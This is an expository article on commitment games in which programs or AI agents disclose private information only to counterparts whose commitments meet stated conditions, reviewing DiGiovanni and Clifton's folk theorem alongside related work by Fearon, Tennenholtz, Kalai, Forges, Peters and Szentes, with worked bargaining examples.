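# Conditional disclosure of private information in commitment games between AI agents

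## Commitment and private information in games between programs

In a commitment game, each player submits a commitment device instead of choosing an action directly. The device determines the player's action in an underlying game, called the base game, as a function of the devices the other players submit. One example of a device is a contract that binds one party only if the other signs. Another is a computer program that reads the other players' code before it acts, which is why researchers on cooperation between AI agents are interested in these games. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to devices that also control what their owners reveal.

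The extension is meant for a common situation in which two agents could both gain from a deal, but the terms depend on facts that only one of them knows and that the other could use to do harm. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries are on the verge of war over some territory, and one does not know how strong the other's army is. Inspectors could find out, and the two governments could then agree on a split that reflects the real balance of strength. But the inspectors would also learn the army's weak point, which their government could then attack. So the second country may keep the inspectors out, and the two may fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

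### Types and Bayesian games

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the standard way to model games in which players have private information. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws a type for each player, which covers everything that player privately knows, such as its costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about its rival. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, which game theorists call the common prior. The firms still don't know each other's costs, but they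 can use these odds to calculate what price to set.

A game of this form is a Bayesian game. Its usual solution is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given what the others' types would do. In symbols, let $t_i$ be player $i$'s type, $t_{-i}$ the types of the others, $q$ the common prior and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. A plan $a$, which assigns an action to each type, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if for every $i$ and every $t_i$ the action $a_i(t_i)$ maximises

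$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim q(\cdot\mid t_i)}\; u_i\big(t,\,(a_i',\,a_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big)$$

over all the actions $a_i'$ open to player $i$. Nothing in this definition makes the outcome a good one. The players may all be choosing sensibly and still end up somewhere that every one of them would pay to leave.

### Two causes of failed cooperation

War is the clearest case, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out why it is puzzling. Suppose two states must divide 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each side, so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting. As long as fighting costs something, the states are not unusually fond of risk and the prize is divisible, some such range exists. Fearon's question is what could stop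 rational leaders from settling inside it, and he gives two main answers. (He also considers prizes that nobody can divide, but finds this less convincing, since states can usually add side-payments.)

One answer is private information together with a reason to misrepresent it. If a state does not know how willing its rival is to fight, a bigger demand gains more when the rival gives way but makes war more likely. Fearon shows that under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war. Asking the rival does not help, because it would make whichever announcement leads to the smallest demand, whatever its resolve. The announcement therefore carries no information.

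Sometimes a state withholds the truth more because disclosure would harm it than because it wants to deceive. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. A better-informed Russia might have made concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A way to prove the army's quality would have overcome the disbelief but would not have protected the plan.

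Fearon's other answer is the inability to commit, which doesn't require private information. In a version of the example where whichever state attacks first wins three times out of four, a surprise attack is worth 55 dollars to either side, and no division of 100 dollars gives both that much. Both states know that an even split is better than a war in which neither has the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks it more likely that they narrow the range of workable bargains, which makes any private information harder to deal with. The two causes are separate, but each can make the other worse.

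### Programs that read each other

Commitment devices can let players make commitments they otherwise could not, and the best-known demonstration uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), in which language models wrote programs to play games of this kind.

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
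|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who choose actions directly get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets the players submit programs instead, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

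The program is also brittle because it will defect against a version of itself that differs only by an added comment, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Programs that simulate each other, the subject of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), do not depend on matching text.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) puts programs, contracts and hired agents into one framework. In one example, each spouse in a divorce may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

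Conditional promises can be impossible to keep together. Imagine two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. No pair of prices satisfies both adverts. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each commitment device to respond to the other device, never to the action that device produces. In the shops' case, every advert must give a definite price for every advert the competitor might print. A promise to match the competitor's posted price is allowed because that price is printed in the competitor's advert before anyone works out what the shops will charge.

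### What a folk theorem is

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a much more general result called a folk theorem, which states that practically any reasonable division of the gains can be an equilibrium. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where specialists knew the result well before anyone published it. Repetition sustains these equilibria because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Devices that read each other can punish cheating within a single round.

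What counts as reasonable has two parts. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some way of playing the game produces them. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others did their worst to it:

$$v_i=\min_{s_{-i}}\;\max_{s_i}\;u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$$

Here $s_i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $v_i$ is 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs can reach every such payoff that the players can produce by randomising independently. Each program compares the other programs' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, it plays a strategy that limits that player's payoff to at most $v_i$.

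Kalai and colleagues dropped the requirement that players randomise independently, which can raise payoffs considerably. In one of their games, two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. When the players randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can reach is 3⅛ each, by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, they would average 5 each. The devices Kalai and colleagues construct produce the coin toss without an outside referee. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other's number is random.

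A folk theorem shows which payoffs are possible in equilibrium, but not which will occur. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs include 3 each, 1 each, and 4 for one player with 1.5 for the other, which they get if one always cooperates and the other defects half the time. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect that the parties would have to talk first.

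### Why open source code does not remove the second cause

Everything so far assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. When they don't, an agent could reveal its private information by sharing all its source code. But DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the other side may then be able to read that information without having revealed any of its own.

Suppose a buyer's program is written to accept any price up to 80, which is what the goods are worth to the buyer. A seller who reads the code learns this limit. The buyer's program could protect the buyer in this sale by refusing to deal with any seller's program that takes advantage of the limit. But that condition controls only what the buyer's program does, so the seller can still use the number in the next negotiation or pass it on. Copy-checking has another problem, because two programs containing their owners' different secrets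 are not copies of each other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest fixing this by separating the code for the strategy from the code that holds the private information, and sharing only the former. A country could then show that its program demands 60 percent of the territory if its army is strong and 40 percent if it is weak, without revealing the army's actual strength. But the other country cannot check which case applies, so a weak country has a reason to pretend to be strong. Forges (2013) shows in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that, with conditional commitments and private information, players can reach only incentive-compatible payoffs, meaning those that give no type of player a reason to pass itself off as another. This rules out some deals that would benefit everyone.

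Commitments can still pass on information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Two people live at two of the places, each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and it takes both of them to dig. If they cannot communicate, they meet at the treasure at most two times in three. If each can choose between two commitment devices, they can do better. A stubborn device stays at home, while a flexible one goes to the other person's home if the other's device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. If each person picks the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their home, they always meet at the treasure. This works because, unlike the countries on the verge of war, the two want the same thing and neither could gain by misleading the other.

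### Showing a commitment and showing facts

Those countries lack a way to prove a fact. Verifiable disclosure is disclosure that a player can withhold but cannot fake. In the formal model, a player with type $t_i$ shows the others a set of types that must contain $t_i$. The smallest such set, $\{t_i\}$, reveals the type completely, and the set of all possible types reveals nothing. In the war example, the second country's army is either strong or weak and its weak point is in one of two places, which makes four types. Showing the set of the two strong types would prove strength without revealing the location. Inspections cannot be that selective, because inspectors see everything once they are inside.

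Disclosure is unconditional if it does not depend on what the other side has committed to. This is sometimes enough, because others may suspect that a silent player has something bad to hide. But the second country has a good reason to stay silent even when its army is strong, and once it lets the inspectors in, nothing stops their government from using what they find. Disclosure is conditional if it happens only when the other side's device meets a stated condition. The country could admit inspectors only from a government whose device already binds it to the peaceful split and rules out the attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents that can disclose conditionally can reach efficient outcomes in equilibrium, including some that unconditional disclosure cannot achieve.

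Conditional disclosure requires an agent to let others inspect its commitment before it reveals any private information. Full source code can expose both at once, and the choice of device can also reveal a player's type, as it does in the treasure hunt. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction, every type of a player submits the same device and the type enters only as a hidden input, so the others learn nothing about the type from seeing the device. In practice, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge, an agent must also somehow convince the other side that the code it has shared is the code that will determine what it does.

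## What agents can achieve when disclosure depends on the other side's commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when devices can control disclosure as well as action, the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each type at least what it could secure against the harshest punishment. Any efficient payoff that meets this minimum is therefore attainable. They claim this for all efficient payoffs, which is slightly too broad. For example, selling goods for 6 to a buyer who values them at 5 is efficient, because any lower price would hurt the seller, but the buyer would do better to walk away.

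### Four conditions on payoffs

A policy $\mu$ assigns to each combination of types $t$ a probability distribution over the players' actions. The players can coordinate their random choices because they all observe a common signal $c$, like a public coin toss. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the players don't need a trusted party to supply this signal, since they could all use the same natural source of randomness.

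A payoff $x$ lists what each type of each player can expect. It is feasible if some policy produces it, so that for every player $j$ and every type $t_j$

$$x_j(t_j)=\mathbb{E}_{t_{-j}\sim q(\cdot\mid t_j)}\;u_j\big(t,\mu(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

Now suppose the others set out to punish player $j$ with a policy $\tau_{-j}$, which may depend on their own types but not on $j$'s. The payoff $x$ is interim individually rational if, for each player $j$, there is a punishment $\tau_{-j}$ such that every type $t_j$ satisfies

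$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}_{t_{-j}\sim q(\cdot\mid t_j)}\;u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j}(\cdot\mid t_{-j}))\big).$$

"Interim" refers to the stage at which players know their own types but not each other's. The punishers may not know whether they face a strong type or a weak one, so the same punishment has to deter both.

Incentive compatibility is about lying. Suppose the policy treated player $j$ as type $s_j$ when its real type was $t_j$. A feasible payoff is incentive compatible if no type would gain from this:

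$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t_{-j}\sim q(\cdot\mid t_j)}\;u_j\big(t,\mu(\cdot\mid s_j,t_{-j})\big)\quad\text{for all } t_j, s_j.$$

Finally, a policy $\mu$ is ex post efficient at $t$ if no other policy $\tilde\mu$ has $u_i(t,\tilde\mu)\ge u_i(t,\mu)$ for every player $i$, with strict inequality for at least one. This comparison uses the players' actual types.

### The device and the proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton's device has two parts. The disclosure function $y$ takes the other players' devices as input and returns, for each of those players, 1 to disclose the owner's exact type or 0 to disclose nothing. The response function $r$ takes the other devices and the signal as input and returns an action.

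To build an equilibrium, choose a policy $\mu$ whose payoff is feasible and interim individually rational. Let $d=(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ be the devices the players are supposed to submit and $d'$ the ones they actually submit. Player $i$'s device then works as follows:

$$y^i(d'_{-i})_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } d'_j=d_j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad r^i(d'_{-i},c)=\begin{cases}\mu^c_i(t)&\text{if } d'_{-i}=d_{-i}\\ \hat\tau^c_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

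Here $\mu^c(t)$ is the target action profile, the actions the policy selects once everyone has seen the signal. The punishment policy $\hat\tau$ is $\tau_{-j}$ from the previous definition when $j$ is the only player with the wrong device, and can be anything when several players have the wrong device. Both functions depend on the other devices themselves, which avoids the circularity of the two shops' adverts.

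Suppose first that everyone submits the intended device. Every disclosure function returns 1 for every player, so all players learn all the types. Each device can then play the target action, and each type $t_j$ receives $x_j(t_j)$.

Suppose instead that player $j$ submits some other device. The remaining devices still match each other, so their owners exchange types and can carry out the punishment $\tau_{-j}(\cdot\mid t_{-j})$. They show $j$ nothing. Whatever $j$'s new device is, it ends up choosing some action $a'_j$ without having learned anyone else's type. Therefore

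$$\mathbb{E}\,u_j\big(t,(a'_j,\tau_{-j})\big)\;\le\;\max_{a_j}\,\mathbb{E}\,u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j})\big)\;\le\;x_j(t_j).$$

The first inequality holds because $a'_j$ is one of the actions in the maximum, and the second is the interim individual rationality condition. No type of any player gains by switching alone, so the devices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The argument doesn't need incentive compatibility because it assumes that every type can prove exactly what it is. A type that would prefer the treatment meant for another type can't get it, since it cannot prove something false. It can only show its true type or submit a device that doesn't, and the other agents respond to such a device with the punishment. If an agent can only assert its type, incentive compatibility is needed again.

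The proof also depends on the devices continuing to disclose to each other after someone deviates, while disclosing nothing to the deviator. Suppose, for example, that three firms share an account. Locking one of them out takes a password in two halves, and each of the other two firms knows one half. They can lock out a deviator only if they show each other their halves, and the deviator could undo the lock if it saw the halves too. The punishers don't need to know the deviator's type, since $\tau_{-j}$ deters every type at once.

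The construction is as brittle as Tennenholtz's program, since it punishes even a device that would have disclosed the same facts and chosen the same action. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that responds to how other programs behave. This avoids most of the brittleness but makes the program slightly exploitable.

### Why a player may decline to commit

Conversely, every equilibrium payoff is feasible and interim individually rational. It is feasible because whatever the devices do is itself a policy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work, argue by contradiction that it is also interim individually rational. If some type received less than it could secure for itself, it would switch to a device that plays its best action.

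This argument assumes that the others' devices cannot see which action the switching player has fixed. If they could, they could tailor the punishment to that action. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a trend setter does better when the two players choose different styles and a copier does better when they choose the same one. The player who gets the outcome it prefers receives 3 and the other receives 1. Each player can also give up, which is worse for it. If the trend setter has to submit a device that visibly plays style A, the copier's device can match it and hold the trend setter to 1. If the copier has to guess, its harshest punishment is to choose each style half the time, which gives the trend setter an average of 2.

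DiGiovanni and Clifton deal with this in a footnote by letting a player decline to commit. The other players' devices can respond to the refusal but not to the action the player then takes. Kalai and colleagues had included the same option in their framework and called it private play. With this option, the converse holds. Let $\tau_{-j}$ be what the others' devices do when player $j$ declines. That response is the same for every action $j$ might choose, so each type of $j$ can get its best payoff against $\tau_{-j}$ by declining. In equilibrium no type gains by declining, which is what interim individual rationality requires.

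The right to decline offers limited protection. A player who declines keeps its freedom of action and its secrets, but the others may treat declining as a deviation and punish it as hard as they can. Declining doesn't restore the game the players would have had if nobody had a commitment device.

### What earlier frameworks allow

In Kalai and colleagues' framework, players have no private information for their devices to disclose. Forges adds private information, which players learn before they choose their devices. The achievable equilibrium payoffs are then exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton add verifiable, conditional disclosure and get the same result without requiring incentive compatibility.

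In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) study what players can achieve when they can write any contract that a formal language can express, including contracts that refer to each other. Each finite text in such a language has a unique number, called its Gödel code, so a contract can specify one action if the other contract has a certain code and a different action if it does not. They obtain a folk theorem when players have no private information. When players do have private information, the contracts achieve less than a central mechanism designer could by collecting reports from all the players and telling them what to do.

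Because the contracts are public, a player's types must write different contracts if they are to be treated differently, and anyone who reads the contract learns the type, including a player who is about to deviate. The working-paper version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives a small game in which this makes different treatment unworkable. One player is informed and has two equally likely types, and the other is uninformed. Each cell lists the informed player's payoff first.

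| Informed player's action | Type 1, other plays b1 | Type 1, other plays b2 | Type 2, other plays b1 | Type 2, other plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| a2 | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to play a1 and b1 when the type is 1, and a2 and b2 when it is 2, which gives them 3 each. But the uninformed player could gain by switching actions, so the informed player needs a punishment that limits the uninformed player to at most 3. If the contract has already revealed that the type is 1, the harshest punishment is to play a1 with probability 5/6. The uninformed player then gets 19/6 (about 3.17), more than the 3 it gets by cooperating. The same is true for type 2, so the players cannot sustain the agreement.

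If the uninformed player doesn't know the type, the informed player can punish it by choosing a2 when the type is 1 and a1 when the type is 2. Whichever action the uninformed player picks, it then gets 4 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 1.5. This is less than 3, so devices that withhold the type from a deviator can sustain the payoffs of 3 each. A central designer can also sustain them, because the informed player's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 if it lied about its type and was believed.

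DiGiovanni and Clifton describe Peters and Szentes' contracts as disclosing unconditionally. That is right about the timing, but the contracts don't prove a player's type, because a player can always submit the contract meant for another of its types. The payoffs therefore also have to deter this imitation. Peters and Szentes also identify a large class of cases in which early disclosure does no harm. If types are independent and no player's payoff depends on another player's type, their contracts can achieve everything a central designer can, because learning the others' types does not help a deviator escape punishment.

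| Framework | What a device can respond to | What players disclose | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | the other player's device | nothing, since payoffs are known | feasible, individually rational |
| Forges | the other players' devices | nothing they can prove | feasible, interim individually rational, incentive compatible |
| Peters and Szentes | the full text of the other contracts | whatever the choice of contract gives away, to everyone | in general fewer than a central designer can achieve |
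| DiGiovanni and Clifton | the other players' devices and any types disclosed | proof of type, only to matching devices | feasible, interim individually rational |

All four frameworks let players bind themselves to punishments that they would later prefer not to carry out. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, contracts bind only if they all agree. Otherwise each player does what is best for itself, so a firm that stays out of a cartel doesn't have to fear that a rival has committed to giving its goods away.

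Early disclosure then has a different effect, because it changes what players expect if talks fail. In one of Celik and Peters' examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The first firm's unit cost is 48 or 56, and the second's is 52 or 80. If each cost is equally likely, their formulas give a first firm with a cost of 48 an expected profit of 196 when talks fail and nobody has revealed anything. If the second firm's contract has revealed its cost, the first firm makes 256 half the time and about 128 the other half, an average of about 192. The disclosure therefore makes the first firm slightly more willing to agree. Whether it is dangerous to reveal something before a deal depends considerably on what the parties can commit to doing if they don't reach one.

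### An illustration with a single sale

In an invented example, a seller's cost is 0 or 4 and a buyer's value is 1 or 5, independently and with equal probability. Each names a price, and they trade only if the prices match. Suppose their devices aim at the following prices.

| Cost and value | Gain from trade | Price | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
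| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | none | no trade | 0 | 0 |

The parties trade whenever there is something to gain, so they realise the full expected surplus of (5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The harshest punishment is to name a price the other side would never want to match, which leaves a deviator with nothing. Every type expects more than that from the deal, since a buyer with value 5 expects 1.5, a buyer with value 1 expects 0.25, and the seller's expected payoffs are symmetric. The payoffs are feasible, interim individually rational and efficient, so conditional disclosure can sustain them.

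The scheme fails if neither side can prove its claims. A buyer who values the item at 5 but claims to value it at 1 pays 0.5 when the seller's cost is 0 and doesn't trade when it is 4. By lying, the buyer gains 4.5 half the time, or 2.25 on average, compared with 1.5 for telling the truth. A seller with a cost of 0 is equally tempted to claim a cost of 4.

Better prices can't repair this. Let $q_{01}$ be the probability that the parties trade when the cost is 0 and the value is 1, and so on for the other pairs. A buyer worth 5 can always pretend to be worth 1. It would then trade as often and pay as much as a buyer worth 1, but it would value the goods at 4 more. To keep it honest, the scheme must give it at least

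$$4\cdot\frac{q_{01}+q_{41}}{2}$$

on top of what a buyer worth 1 gets, which cannot be less than zero if participation is voluntary. Economists call this an information rent. A seller with a cost of 0 must likewise get at least $4\,(q_{45}+q_{41})/2$. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the two rents together cost on average at least

$$q_{01}+q_{45}+2q_{41}.$$

If no outsider adds money, the rents have to come out of the surplus, which is $\tfrac14(5q_{05}+q_{01}+q_{45}-3q_{41})$. Putting the two together and rearranging gives

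$$3\,(q_{01}+q_{45})+11\,q_{41}\;\le\;5\,q_{05}\;\le\;5.$$

Full efficiency needs $q_{01}=q_{45}=1$, which would make the left side 6. Honest trade allows at most $q_{01}+q_{45}=5/3$, so the surplus is at most $\tfrac14(5+\tfrac53)=\tfrac53$, or about 1.67. A scheme that reaches this limit sets the price at 2.5 when the cost is 0 and the value is 5. In the two cases where the gain is only 1, trade happens five times in six, at a price of 1 or 4. Posing as a weaker type is unattractive because these good deals occasionally fail.

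Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general version of this. If cost and value are drawn independently from overlapping continuous ranges, no voluntary, incentive-compatible scheme without outside money produces every worthwhile trade. With only a few possible types, whether such a scheme exists depends on the numbers. If the cost were 0 or 3 and the value 2 or 5, the rents would come to 1.5 out of a surplus of 2.25, and prices of 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5 would support honest and fully efficient trade. Conditional disclosure adds to total surplus only where the rents would otherwise exceed the surplus from trade. In the first version of the sale, it adds 0.083, or 5 percent.

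### Beliefs, shared randomness and groups

The theorem assumes that the players share a common prior. The prices in the illustration don't rely on this, because neither side ever loses from a trade, but other equilibria do. Suppose the price for a cost of 4 and a value of 5 were 5.5, with the others unchanged. A buyer with a value of 5 would lose 0.5 if the seller's cost was 4 and gain 2.5 if it was 0. At even odds, it would expect to gain 1 and would take part. If it thought the seller's cost was 90 percent likely to be 4, it would expect to lose 0.2 and would not. Agents from different developers, trained on different data, may well disagree by that much. The example also shows that the guarantee is interim, meaning that a player can be right to submit its device and still be bound to a loss once it sees the other's type.

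The shared signal raises a more technical problem. When the harshest punishment is random, it works because the deviator can't predict it, so the proof treats the deviator's action as independent of the punishers' draw. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's set-up, however, every device reads the same signal, including a deviator's. If the copier's device used that signal to pick a style, the trend setter's device could read it, pick the other style and receive 3 every time. The trend setter would then do better by breaking an agreement that gave it 2.5. Kalai and colleagues faced the same problem, since a device that sees the other device may see which punishment is coming, and they chose their set of devices to rule this out. The obvious fix is for punishers to hide their randomness from the deviator, as they do their types. The sale doesn't need this fix, because the punishment there is simply not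 to trade.

An equilibrium of this kind also protects against only one deviator at a time, which matters when there are more than two agents. Suppose three players divide 300 dollars by majority vote, and their devices are set to give each player 100. A single deviator would get nothing, because the other two would outvote it. But two players who deviated together could outvote the third and take 150 each. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't specify a response to several deviators, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't require one. Kalai and colleagues point to work by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) on strong equilibria, from which no group can profitably deviate, but that is a much stricter standard than the folk theorem's.

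### Choosing among equilibria

The theorem's most serious gap, which other folk theorems share, is that it gives the players no way to choose among the equilibria. In the sale, suppose the seller prefers prices of 4, 0.9 and 4.9 for the three pairs of types that should trade, and the buyer prefers 1, 0.1 and 4.1. Either list would work if both sides adopted it, because every type would expect to gain and all the worthwhile trades would happen.

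Now suppose each side submits the device that goes with its own list. The seller's device checks whether the buyer's device is the one that goes with the seller's list. Since it isn't, the seller's device discloses nothing and names a price that the buyer won't match. The buyer's device does the same. No trade takes place, and the whole surplus of 1.75 is lost, even though both parties wanted to trade and could have proved everything relevant. Neither learns the other's secret. This pair of devices is not an equilibrium, because either side would gain by switching to the other's list. But the players choose at the same time, and each may have expected the other to switch.

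DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the problem and expect that agents will need either to coordinate on a target beforehand or to be flexible about which targets they accept. Talking first would help, but agents discussing prices would also be bargaining over them. Kalai and colleagues also mention restricting the available devices so that only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones, can be equilibria. Someone would then have to decide what counts as fair and get every developer to accept that definition.

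On flexibility, DiGiovanni and Clifton cite *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny and colleagues, 2021), which studied the same difficulty in learning agents. Standard methods for training agents to cooperate tend to fail when there are several reasonable ways to share the gains and the agents have learned different ones. Stastny and colleagues built policies that can follow more than one norm, depending on the other agent, and these cooperated considerably more often. In the sale, each device could carry a set of acceptable price lists and disclose to any device bound to one of them. But if sellers know that buyers' devices accept many lists, a seller does best to accept only its favourite. Stastny and colleagues conclude that some failures will remain, because an agent that cooperates with more partners is also easier to exploit.

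*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds on an idea of Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) to limit the damage from disagreement rather than prevent it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players' programs behave that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever the original outcome was. The programs first work out what would happen by default. If that is bad for both and they can both accept something better, they play the better outcome instead. Such a program can make the same opening demand as before, so its owner gives up little by being willing to renegotiate.

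Their guarantee is that players who choose sensibly, given their own beliefs, will each get at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them, even if they haven't agreed in advance on a particular improvement. The value of this guarantee depends on the game. Kalai and colleagues describe a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child, in which each side may insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, they get 3 and 2 respectively. If both insist, both get 0. The lowest efficient payoff is 2, so renegotiation would raise the payoffs of two players who both insist from 0 to at least 2 each. In the sale, one efficient outcome gives the buyer nothing and another gives the seller nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is no better than walking away, although renegotiation might still lead to a trade.

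The guarantee also assumes, roughly, that a player does not expect the other side's program to treat that player worse for being willing to renegotiate. This seems reasonable when the player is only willing to escape a result that is bad for everyone, but less obviously so when the other side could respond by raising its demands. In the sale, the programs would also have to identify which trades are better than no trade, which depends on facts that their owners have not yet disclosed. Each device would need a second disclosure condition to use if the first failed. The 2023 theorem covers such devices only in that it covers any outcome the players can agree on beforehand.

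Even if the agents agreed on a target, it might be a bad one. In one equilibrium, the seller takes the whole surplus by charging prices of 5, 1 and 5. The buyer gains nothing from any of these trades, but it would also gain nothing by deviating. Without proof of the buyer's value, the seller can leave the buyer with nothing only by always charging 5, which loses the sale to a buyer whose value is 1. The surplus is then 1.5. Proof raises it to 1.75, and in this equilibrium the seller gets the whole increase. In another equilibrium, nobody trades.

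A player can even end up worse off with commitment devices than without them. In the game with one informed player, the uninformed player gets 2.5 on average in ordinary play without contracts. Because the threat of punishment can hold that player to 1.5, the commitment game has an equilibrium in which the uninformed player gets 1.5 and the informed player about 2.6. The uninformed player accepts this because the other side's device would punish it for declining. The player who sets the terms of such a device, or first makes its demand credible, may gain far more from conditional disclosure than the player whose information it was meant to protect.

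## When the power to disclose is not enough by itself

Conditional disclosure requires devices that bind their owners and that the other side can inspect. Letting each agent prove the relevant facts whenever it wants to would be simpler, and there is a strong argument that this is often enough. Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a player who can prove the truth will usually end up doing so, because everyone else treats silence as bad news. Game theorists call this unraveling.

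### How silence unravels

Suppose a seller knows whether a machine is worth 100, 60 or 20 dollars, each equally likely, and can prove its value for free. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect the machine to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 60, and a seller with a machine worth 100 would do better to prove it. Once those sellers disclose, buyers know that a silent seller's machine is worth 60 or 20, so they pay 40. A seller whose machine is worth 60 then does better to prove that too. Only sellers with machines worth 20 are left, so buyers pay a silent seller 20 and learn the value of every machine, even though no seller made disclosure conditional on anything.

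Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, worked out how far this reasoning extends to games in which players don't all want to look as good as possible. Suppose everyone else discloses truthfully. Let $v_i(s_i\mid t_i)$ be what player $i$ of type $t_i$ would expect to get if it could convince the others that its type was $s_i$ and then act to its own best advantage. Type $t_i$ wants to masquerade as $s_i$ if

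$$v_i(s_i\mid t_i)>v_i(t_i\mid t_i).$$

We can draw an arrow from $t_i$ to $s_i$ whenever this holds. In the machine example, the arrows run from 20 to 60, from 20 to 100 and from 60 to 100. If a player says nothing or something vague, the others can assume it is a type that no other type would want to imitate. In the example, this is the seller whose machine is worth 20. The player then gains nothing by concealing its type. Such a type exists for every possible message as long as the arrows form no loop. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that if there are no loops and each type can prove what it is, the game has an equilibrium in which every player discloses everything. Their examples include voters who debate before choosing between two options.

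DiGiovanni and Clifton cite this result as guaranteeing full unraveling, which slightly overstates it. The result shows that full disclosure is one equilibrium, but there may be others. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, because any group of types that stayed silent together would include one that strictly preferred to separate itself from the rest (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang 2024, *From Design to Disclosure*).

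### What stops the unraveling

A seller who can disclose may still stay silent if proof costs too much. If proving the machine's value costs 25 dollars, a seller with a machine worth 60 dollars makes 35 by disclosing. If only the best machines come with proof, buyers pay 40 dollars for a machine without it, so this seller does better by staying silent. Economists including Jovanovic and Verrecchia studied such costs in the early 1980s.

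Another obstacle, which Dye analysed in 1985, is that others may not know whether a player has any proof to show. Suppose half of all sellers have lost their paperwork, regardless of what their machines are worth. If everyone who can prove a value of 100 or 60 does so, the machines of silent sellers are worth 50 on average, and buyers pay that much for them. A seller who could prove that a machine is worth 20 therefore keeps quiet. A seller with a machine worth 100 but no papers also gets only 50.

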